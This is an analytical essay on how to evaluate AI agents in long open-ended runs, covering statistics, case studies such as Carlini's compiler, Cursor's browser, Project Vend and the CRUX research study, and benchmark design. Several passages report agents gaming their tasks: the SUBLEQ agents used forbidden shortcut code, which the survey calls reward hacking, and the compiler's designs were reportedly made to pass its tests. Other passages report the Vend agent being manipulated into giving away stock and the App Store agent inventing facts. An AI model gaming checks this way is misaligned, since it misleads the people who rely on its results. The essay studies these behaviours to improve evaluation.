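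$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

An agent that has published an app in its only attempt may succeed nearly every time, or only about once in 20 attempts. A single failure is no more informative, since it rules out only success rates above 95%. The name "upper-bound elicitation" is slightly misleading because a success sets a lower bound on what an agent can do, and a failure doesn't show that the task is beyond it.

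Comparing agents is even harder. If two agents each have a 50% chance of finishing a task and each tries once, half the time one will finish and the other won't. A few more runs can reveal a very large gap. If one agent succeeds in all three of its runs and the other fails in all three, equally good agents would produce that split by chance at most one time in 20. Small gaps take far more runs to detect. An evaluator needs about 390 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 50%.

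### What more attempts would cost

Estimating an agent's success rate to within about ten percentage points would take a hundred runs. That would cost $100,000 for a task like the App Store experiment, at $1,000 a run, and $2 million for one like Carlini's compiler, at $20,000 a run. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time would take about 780 runs in total, which would cost about $780,000 at the lower price and $15.6 million at the higher one.

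The first few repeats are the best value. Five runs of a $20,000 task cost as much as 100 runs of a $1,000 task, but if all five succeed, the lower bound on the success rate rises from 5% after the first run to 55% after the fifth.

Some people care less about the success rate than about whether an agent will succeed at least once if it keeps trying. Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts pass@k. The chance that one attempt fails is $1-p$, so the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, and:

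$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 10% success rate and 20 attempts, pass@k is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A spammer whose agent gets one app in ten past Apple's reviewers will probably get at least one published by submitting 20. The same agent is nearly useless to a company that wants its own app published on time. Its usefulness depends on who bears the consequences of the failures and whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. Apple tells the spammer which apps passed, but somebody with 20 different contracts drafted by an agent would need a lawyer to find the good one.

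The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. GPT-6 Astra gained much less from repeated attempts at ShellBench than the formula predicts, because it couldn't solve some tasks no matter how many times it tried. Similarly, if every attempt to publish an app runs into the same security dialog, the twentieth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

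### The case for testing the best case

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. One success under favourable conditions can be enough to act on when the question is what agents may soon be able to do. Apple, for example, doesn't need to know whether agents succeed in 20% or 80% of cases before it starts thinking about spam. AI's abilities usually improve faster than society adopts them, which gives institutions time to prepare, and testing the best case can give them more.

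Best-case tests don't require evaluators to design hundreds of tasks or build an elaborate sandbox, so they can be run soon after someone suspects a new ability exists. Developers also have fewer alternatives than they used to. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude Mythos Preview model saturated many of its "most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", which left the company relying more on noisier methods.

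A single successful run does not show how soon agents will be able to do the task reliably. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts today may succeed nearly every time in six months, or its reliability may improve slowly, as in Rabanser and colleagues' study, where agents' reliability lagged far behind their accuracy. Evaluators have to repeat the task with later models to estimate how long the improvement will take.

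Even the modest claim that an agent can do a task faces several objections. The run may have been lucky. Developers may publish only the runs that worked. The people who ran the experiment usually judge it too, and readers may credit the agent with work that humans did.

Selective reporting can make one successful run look like much stronger evidence than it is. Suppose 20 teams each try a task at which agents succeed 10% of the time. The chance that at least one team will have a success to publish is 88%. A reader who sees only that success may think the success rate $p$ is at least 5%. If the reader knew only that at least one of 20 attempts had worked, the lower bound would be about 0.26%.

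Kapoor and colleagues accept most of these objections and offer partial remedies. They recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar where possible, publishing logs so that others can check the analysis, and recording when, why and how people intervene. They also plan to publish a new CRUX evaluation every month or two, which would reduce selective reporting if they publish failures as readily as successes. But they made only one full attempt at the App Store task, which shows how hard the first recommendation is to follow. Published logs don't reveal unreported runs, and records of interventions usually start with the run, when people may already have done much of the work.

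### A compiler that outsiders could test

Carlini's compiler is a good test of the objection that experimenters judge their own work, because he published the code. He ran each of 16 agents in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, producing a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust.

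The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor. It also compiles the database Postgres and the game Doom, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But even with all optimisations on, the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with none. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. Claude's compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes for this code, and the limit is 32, so it hands that part to GCC. Carlini disclosed all of this himself. He tried hard to fix several of the limitations but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features.

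Other people soon found more problems. The first complaint on the project's public page was that the compiler could not compile "hello world", a simple beginner's program, without extra set-up. Lattner (2026), who built Clang, one of the main C compilers, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called the project a milestone and compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. But he thought several design choices were made to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem, and that the compiler would therefore not work well far beyond its test suite.

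Lattner also questioned how much of the work was new. The agents had no internet access, but he considers it clear that Claude was trained on the code of GCC and LLVM (the project that includes Clang) and in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. But it means that the run, though strong evidence that Claude can build a large, well-understood kind of program, is much weaker evidence that it could build one nobody has written before.

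Anyone can check most of these results without repeating the two-week run, because they can test whether the published compiler builds Linux as often as they like. The sample size of one limits only what we can conclude about the process, since we don't know whether Claude would make as good a compiler in a second run.

Carlini's earlier attempts help a little with that question. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced the one that compiled Linux. Each change was a large improvement, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The scaffold is a more plausible explanation, since Carlini describes the team of parallel agents as a new approach that greatly expands what Claude can do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from his work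 rather than from the models.

The $20,000 price covers the model but also leaves out Carlini's own labour. He says most of his effort went into the tests and other parts of the environment that kept the agents on track. Because of that work, the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is a necessary qualification.

### A browser and the attempts before it

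Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, chose an even larger project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work and split it into tasks, which others carried out. Most of the work used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The cost is unclear, so nobody can say how much success this method achieves per dollar. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues gives about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, but Lin mentions "trillions of tokens". When Lin demonstrated the system a week later, the display for a single group of agents showed about 12.9 billion after about 46 hours, apparently the number of tokens sent to the model. The survey's estimate is therefore probably too low. At the survey's implied price per token, a trillion tokens would cost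 between $3 million and $17 million, though discounts for repeated text could make the real figure much smaller. Lin's trillions may also include other runs.

Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 changes to the code and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had published a video and the code, but it gave no instructions for running the code and didn't say which version, if any, worked. embedding-shapes concluded that Cursor had shown only that agents can produce a lot of text.

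That conclusion didn't last long. Cursor added instructions, and Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was readable, though a quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated. Willison was impressed, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

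Both critics were right about what they tested, because the code did not build on 16 January but did three days later. Cursor could have avoided the dispute by publishing one working version with its announcement. The repairs also leave some doubt about the agents' autonomy, because Willison doesn't say whether people or agents made them.

The project's aim explains some of the errors. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says that he built the browser to study how large numbers of agents work together and never meant it to be usable software. About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Requiring every change to compile would have slowed them down, so he let them introduce small errors that other agents would soon fix. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, didn't work, and one of the agents had switched it off. Another Cursor engineer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't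 delete Chrome for it. The project went quite well as a test of coordination but failed as a test of whether agents can build a browser that people would use, and much of the public argument was between people who had different tests in mind.

"From scratch" also needs qualification. The agents used an existing library to lay out some pages. Lin thinks they should perhaps have written that code themselves, but he hadn't told them which libraries were allowed.

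Lin's claim that nobody intervened during the week is probably accurate, since the system let him stop the agents but not steer them once they had started. But Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a series of earlier designs that failed. A single agent lost track of the work and declared success too early. Twenty agents coordinating through a shared file did about as much work as one to three agents. A later design gave one agent so many duties that it stopped assigning tasks and sometimes did nothing. After each failure, Lin's team studied the logs, changed the design and rewrote the instructions.

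The celebrated week-long run was the best of several attempts. Pass@k doesn't describe this process because the attempts weren't independent: people learned from each one. If Lin had published only the final run, readers would have greatly overestimated how easily agents can do such work. Because he also published the failures, other developers know which designs to avoid, and evaluators can see that the successful run depended on weeks of human research.

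### Help that supplies the idea

In an experiment with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, human help during the run made the difference between failure and success. Dimitris Papailiopoulos (dimitrisp), a computer scientist and one of Kapoor's co-authors, describes the experiment in *Can You Train a Computer?* He asked both agents to make a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, act as a simple computer. The survey lists the cost as ordinary subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month.

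The computer had only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number in memory from another and stores the result. If the result is zero or less, the computer jumps to a specified instruction. Otherwise it goes on to the next. With enough memory, a programmer can write any program using only this instruction. The network had to read the whole state of the machine and produce the state after one step, so that running it repeatedly would execute a program. The agents could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they could not write the instruction's logic in ordinary code. The tests included multiplication, division and square roots, and required 99% accuracy.

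In the first round, both agents tried to train a network, failed, and took shortcuts. Codex kept its network but used ordinary code to look up the numbers in memory, round the results and decide when to jump. Its program passed the tests. Claude Code also put the subtraction in ordinary code. When dimitrisp asked whether part of its design was a real transformer, Claude Code said it wasn't and rebuilt the network properly, with weights set by hand. This version passed with only four layers, compared with the nine that dimitrisp's research group had once needed.

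Kapoor and colleagues summarise the unsupervised round as one in which both agents failed and produced reward-hacked solutions. That is a fair account of what the agents did alone, but it omits Claude Code's second design, which was legitimate under the rules. Whether the agent deserves credit for that design depends on whether the question it was asked counts as help. The question contained no technical advice, but it revealed that someone had noticed the shortcut.

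dimitrisp still wanted a network that had learned the instruction from examples. He sent Codex about 26 messages, most of which told it to try harder, train for longer or use a bigger model. Codex worked for about 36 hours and produced 27 versions, but none reached 99%, and they still relied on forbidden code. Claude Code received 22 messages, and some of them contained real ideas. It had been treating every possible number as a separate symbol, which required about 65,000 symbols. dimitrisp suggested breaking the numbers into bytes, which reduced the total to 256. He thinks this was arguably the most important reason the training worked.

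The network Claude Code trained got all of about 3,700 unseen single steps right. It also ran about 800 tests of programs it had never seen and got more than 99.5% correct. It computed the square root of 100 in 61 steps without an error.

These results are convincing evidence that someone can train a transformer to do this, because the code and the trained network are public. But they are poor evidence about which agent is better, because Codex received less useful help and attempted a harder version of the task, with numbers up to about 8 million, compared with 128 for Claude Code. dimitrisp says he would reject the comparison if he were reviewing it as a paper, and that Codex would probably have succeeded with the same guidance.

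Whether this help was legitimate depends on the ability being tested, as with the way Carlini divided his agents' work. Suggesting bytes may be acceptable in a test of engineering, since Claude Code wrote all the code and devised some of the training methods itself. If the test was of independent research, the agent did not pass, because the suggestion solved part of the research problem. Readers can decide because dimitrisp described his messages; a count of 22 interventions would not have given them enough information.

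### A shop that has to keep making money

A shop has to do well every week, so the relevant claim is that the agent usually succeeds. Project Vend, the shop experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, has gone through three phases.

In the first phase, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed stock, prices and customers at a small automated store in Anthropic's office for several weeks. It lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. In the second phase, newer models operated in several locations and made a profit each week. But Kapoor and colleagues recount that when staff at the Wall Street Journal set out to trick the agent, they got it to give its stock away. The survey lists no cost for either phase.

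A run of profitable weeks is better evidence than one success, but the weeks aren't independent attempts, because they share the same agent, the same premises and mostly the same customers. If they were independent, ten successes in a row would put the lower bound on the success rate at 74%, and even that would apply only to weeks like those ten. The earlier profits didn't show how the agent would cope with the journalists, who were a different kind of customer. The improvement between the phases is also hard to attribute, because both the models and the locations changed.

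For the third phase, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

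Human workers do all the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles matters such as hiring, stock and prices. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). This is a sensible protection, but it means Luna doesn't have all the responsibilities of an employer.

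In August, newspapers reported that Luna had fired someone for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. "An AI fired a worker" therefore overstates Luna's role. Remembering a policy and acting on it are part of a manager's job, so the humans did some of that job rather than just removing an incidental obstacle.

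The latest news about the shop is bad. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local news report from September, has a headline saying that the shop has no customers and is losing money fast. One visit can't show that a shop never has customers, but there is no sign of the profit Luna predicted. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company benefits from the attention, which is a reason to want independent accounts. But if it cared only about publicity, it would presumably prefer a profitable shop.

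If the shop fails, that won't prove Luna can't run one. Many new shops lose money, and nobody gave a human manager the same lease and $100,000 for comparison. Luna's months of decisions are more informative than the shop's final profit or loss. Luna can evidently recruit staff and order stock, but it has trouble keeping track of its own rules.

Andon Labs also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models compete to earn the most by inventing and running real businesses. Eight of the businesses it lists had made 11 sales between them, and each had lost between $18 and $503. Eight small failures are better evidence of how agents usually perform than one large failure, although a business that sells funeral programmes online is much easier to manage than a shop with staff.

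### The other surveyed runs

The survey by Kapoor and colleagues covers February 2025 to March 2026. The agents in its remaining six runs are now old, so their limitations may no longer apply to current models.

| Run | Length and cost | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude Plays Pokémon* | Weeks; cost not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Stuck in one cave for about 80 hours |
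| AI Village | Months; about $50,000 a year | Agents made word games and started a newsletter | Invented facts and unproductive loops |
| Office tasks at Epoch AI | Hours; $20–200 a month | Partly copied a web tool and moved an article to new sites | Failed at basic operations on screen |
| Codex design tool | About 25 hours; about $200 | 35,000 lines of code | No independent evaluation of the product |
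| Next.js rewrite | About a week; about $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's functions | Security gaps; relied on existing tests and software |
| Nanochat tuning | Days; under $100 | Cut the time to train a small language model by 11% | Small gains; the agent couldn't explain them |

The design tool is the weakest evidence in the table. An OpenAI employee ran OpenAI's own agent and reported on how it planned and checked its work, but gave little analysis of the finished tool's quality. An outsider can't conclude much about that quality from the length of the code, which is 35,000 lines.

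The Nanochat run was cheaper and is easier to interpret. The researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent change how a small language model was trained, and it ran about 100 five-minute experiments overnight. Each experiment produced a number, so the agent could discard changes that didn't help. Anyone with suitable hardware can train the model with the old and new settings and measure the difference again, without repeating the agent's search.

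## Designs that seek both validity and repeatability

Unlike Karpathy's, most research questions don't come with a number to improve, so experts have to judge the answers, and their judgments are hard to reproduce. Several groups have looked for designs that keep the task close to real work while letting others repeat the test or check the result.

### Shadow evaluations

In its second study, published in August 2026, the CRUX team examined whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Evaluators had mostly tested this in two ways. Some gave agents a measurable target, which leaves out the hard work of deciding what to try. Others submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, which is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a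 second review. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the one that was accepted.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces a third method, the shadow evaluation. The evaluators take the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't remember or look up the authors' findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

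The team used two papers. The question for the first was whether researchers can split an AI model's personality into separate traits and adjust each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The task for the second was to create an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and full access to the web.

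| Criterion | Personality question | Table-data question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The personality agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this measure weak and potentially circular. The table-data agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

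The agents were much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with hardly any technical help. Before the runs, nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a question about this expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but none did.

The team identified five failures from the logs. The agents judged poorly what makes research publishable, and tested their ideas mostly on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They responded to criticism without much imagination, adding caveats where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment. They rarely started over: the table-data agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never changed course in the remaining 100-plus hours. They misjudged time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both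 agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Finally, they lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

OpenClaw may have caused the failures, since a bug had forced the team to reset the table-data agent's session 14 times. The team repeated that question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and nearly all the same failures appeared. The new agent misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. However, it found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, which the first agent had barely done. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but the team changed the model and the scaffold together, so the rerun can't show what either contributed.

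A few failed runs are weak evidence that agents can't do something. The logs strengthen it by showing that the agents stopped with money and time left, so more of both would probably not have helped. However, the set-up required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have contributed to one failure by pushing the table-data agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Newer models have also replaced both of those tested.

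### The graders' own views

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa added, in a comment he said he wouldn't put in a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still answer the question it was given, so the comment suggests that it is hard for graders to set aside their own approach.

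The reviewers are also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of the CRUX core team is an author of the table-data paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. A result that agents are bad at research fits that view. To limit bias, the team recorded predictions beforehand, published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the material.

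It would have helped to give the CRUX reviewers a human-written paper to grade as well, just as METR's maintainers reviewed human-written code alongside the AI's. The CRUX reviewers would have recognised their own work, but outside experts could have graded it and the AI's papers without knowing which was which. Even so, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. Acceptance started at 4 on the six-point scale, and both AI papers would still have fallen short if every score had been a full point higher.

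Other evaluators can repeat the method with new unpublished papers, but each question is a valid test only until its paper is published. The personality paper is now public, so the next agent could read it. An agent that does better on a different paper may have had an easier question.

### Tasks that keep changing

A benchmark can also replace questions before models learn them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of professional work, built with more than 250 experts. An expert submits a finished project that took days or weeks. Engineers turn it into a task that runs on a virtual machine, and other experts check the reference answer and the grading rules.

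The team published only 150 of the tasks. It plans to periodically move private tasks into the public set and retire old public ones, so that a model trained on the published tasks will still be tested on tasks outside its training data.

To avoid using human judges, Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results a program can compare with a reference or clear criteria. They would reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept reproducing a particular game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This makes the score repeatable, but the agent doesn't have to decide what game to make. The CRUX agents failed at decisions of that kind, so an agent could do well on *Agents' Last Exam* and still be poor at open-ended work.

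When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on the easiest level and below 10% on the hardest. The same combination had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. The new tasks left room for improvement, but broken tasks can also lower scores, and 323 of the 1,490 tasks had not yet had their final check.

Refreshing the tasks makes scores hard to compare over time again. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in June on the second batch of First Proof, a test made of previously unseen mathematics problems. If a later model scores 9 on another batch, it may be better at mathematics, or the problems may be easier. Evaluators can link the rounds by reusing tasks or rerunning old models, but only while the tasks stay secret and the models stay available.

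### People as a fixed point

Another way to link the rounds is to have people answer the new questions too. The forecasting website Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for forecasting bots. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. No model can have memorised the answers, because the events haven't happened yet.

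In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, because choosing them by the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky on those questions.

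A little algebra shows why this helps. Let $b_t$ be the bots' ability in season $t$, $h_t$ the professionals' ability, and $d_t$ the difficulty of that season's questions. If difficulty lowers both teams' scores equally, the gap between them is:

$$(b_t - d_t) - (h_t - d_t) = b_t - h_t$$

The difficulty cancels out. If the professionals are as good as they were last season, any change in the gap comes from the bots.

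*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean that the bots and the professionals did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
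| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots had nearly caught up by 2026. The spring gap wasn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better.

The result also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer, all 274 bots combined scored −12.08. When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. It is therefore fair to say that a team of leading bots forecasts as well as the best people, but not that a typical bot does.

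The algebra no longer holds if the two groups find different types of question hard. In spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 3.47 on numeric ones. If the season had consisted only of these two types in equal numbers, the bots would have finished about half a point ahead, with no change in anyone's ability. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, but an organiser would still be wise to keep the mix of question types steady from season to season.

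The professionals may change too. Their team may gain new members or put in less effort. It may also start using AI, in which case better models would improve both teams' results and the gap between them would understate progress.

A human reference weakens if nobody renews it. ForecastBench, a similar test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions. It acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new predictions in the fall.

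Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also raises the problem of copying: a bot that repeats the market price can match good forecasters without forecasting anything. On ForecastBench, the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

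Good Judgment praises Metaculus for keeping its human comparison up to date. It also says that professional forecasters have led "by a large margin" in every competition, but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

Forecasting suits this design because an expert can answer a question fairly quickly. To use it, *Agents' Last Exam* would need people to spend days or weeks on each new task. The experts who supplied its projects have shown that the work is possible, but linking one round to the next would require people to attempt the new tasks under the same conditions as the agents.

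### Expert graders and their replacements

According to Koc and colleagues, OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and for each task experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This avoids one of the CRUX study's biases. The method also suits work with no single right answer, such as a report or a presentation, because the graders only have to say which version is better.

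Repeating GDPval's expert grading requires paying experts to compare the results for each new model, and a different panel may have different preferences. GDPval-AA, the AI-graded version from Artificial Analysis, is cheaper and easier to rerun, but its score measures how another model grades the work.

Suppose experts prefer the agent's work in 45 of 100 comparisons, and an AI grader agrees with them on 80. If the 20 disagreements are evenly split, the agent still wins 45 by the grader's count. If they all favour the agent, it wins 65. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that the AI grader can replace the experts. The evaluator also needs to know which way the disagreements go, and has to check again with each new generation of models, because their work may bias the grader in new ways.

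The CRUX study, in which AI reviewers and human experts judged the same research, is a small example of how AI review can go wrong. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms but also many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents' own review tool mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers could recognise a good one.

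Evaluators can also have experts decide what matters and a model or program check for it. MKA, a benchmark that Koc and colleagues list, has 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria for 200 professional tasks, or about 71 per task, and experts decided how much each criterion counts. Narrow criteria make a disputed grade easier to trace, but they can miss good ideas and absurd mistakes that nobody anticipated.

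### How much to keep secret

Keeping tasks private protects them from contamination, but it also hides errors in them. Users could spot the leak in SWE-bench's git history because they could inspect the tasks. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, so outsiders had to take its early scores largely on trust.

Publishing part of a test is a reasonable compromise. If outsiders checked the 150 public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* and found 15 broken, they could estimate that between 6% and 16% of the whole collection was broken. The estimate is sound only if the public tasks are typical of the rest. Sun and colleagues report that they are, but outsiders can't easily check that.

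The public tasks can also help detect contamination. If a new model improves by 20 points on the public tasks but only five on similar private ones, it has probably learned something about the public set. Once the organisers retire a task, they can publish it with the old attempts, so others can check past scores without revealing the tasks still in use.

FutureEval needs less secrecy than the other designs. Its questions can be public because nobody knows the answers yet, so Metaculus has to hide only the professionals' forecasts. Once the events have happened, anyone can check who was right.

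### Reading and releasing logs

Published logs let other people check a run they can't repeat, but the logs are often too long to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examine a run on the table-data question in which the agents produced about 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 650 hours, or four months of full-time work.

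Sampling helps with some questions. If a reader checks a randomly chosen share $f$ of a log, the chance of missing something that happens $k$ times in separate places is:

$$(1-f)^k$$

Someone who reads a random 10% of a log has a 90% chance of missing a single event, such as the App Store agent inventing a phone number. If a habit appears 20 times, the chance of missing every instance falls to about 12%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find habits, but it will probably miss rare actions, even serious ones.

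Transect is a free software package that covers the whole log in much less time. One set of programs extracts recorded facts, such as when the agent launched a helper or received a message from a person. Another has an AI model label what the agent was doing at each step, using categories the evaluator defines in advance. The software puts these facts and labels on a single timeline, where a reader can click a label to see the original text.

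In this run, the AI model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses. About three-quarters of the tokens went to writing and reviewing the paper, and only about 22,000 to coming up with solutions. This fits the CRUX team's finding that agents settled on an approach too early. Pilditch and colleagues also checked references and could not confirm 18 of the 46 in the agent's paper, compared with four of the 69 in the human authors' paper. Some of the 18 may be real works that the databases lack, but a reader would have to check them.

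The labels are less certain than the facts. The AI model labelled every output five times and gave the same answer each time for about 82% of them, so the labels are fairly consistent. They may still be wrong, and the researchers had no human labels for comparison. Each output also got only one main label, so a hypothesis in the middle of a debugging session might not have been counted.

The choice of categories also affects the findings. An evaluator who expects agents to be uncreative may define "hypothesising" narrowly and then find little of it. Transect saves the definitions, the model's answers and the settings, so another researcher can change a definition and check whether the conclusion still holds.

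Pilditch and colleagues say the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but the CRUX team's list of runs includes none with that model. They also count 57 messages from the human operator, while the CRUX team reports three interventions. They may have analysed a different run, or the two teams may have counted differently, since most of the messages helped with things like permissions. An outsider would need the detailed logs to find out, which the CRUX team did not release for the table-data question because the original paper was still unpublished. Three of the four people who wrote *Transect* also coauthored the CRUX study, so their analysis isn't an independent check.

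### What evaluators should report

After the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues made six recommendations for open-world evaluations:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent during the run, for example with a second agent that flags unusual actions.
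5. Do dry runs to find faults in the set-up.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

Only the fourth can prevent harm. Reading the logs a week later would not have stopped the AI Village's unsolicited emails. The first is harder to follow than it looks. The CRUX coauthors all saw the same results but disagreed about whether their research agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had just stuck to an early idea.

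Dry runs also have a drawback, because each adjustment tailors the set-up more closely to one agent and one task. After its agents explored too little in the research dry runs, for example, the CRUX team told them to explore for longer. That is sensible when the goal is to find out the most an agent can do, but evaluators should also report what they changed and how many attempts they made.

The second CRUX study adds that evaluators should disclose their own positions and any disagreements within the team, and it invites critics to help design later experiments. These practices make a claim easier to check, and most take little time or money compared with another run, but they can't show what would happen if someone ran the test again.

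### Choosing a method

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to draft replies to claims and has to choose between two models. It could run both models on 100 of its old claims in the same week, with the scaffold and budget it plans to use. Experienced staff would then grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

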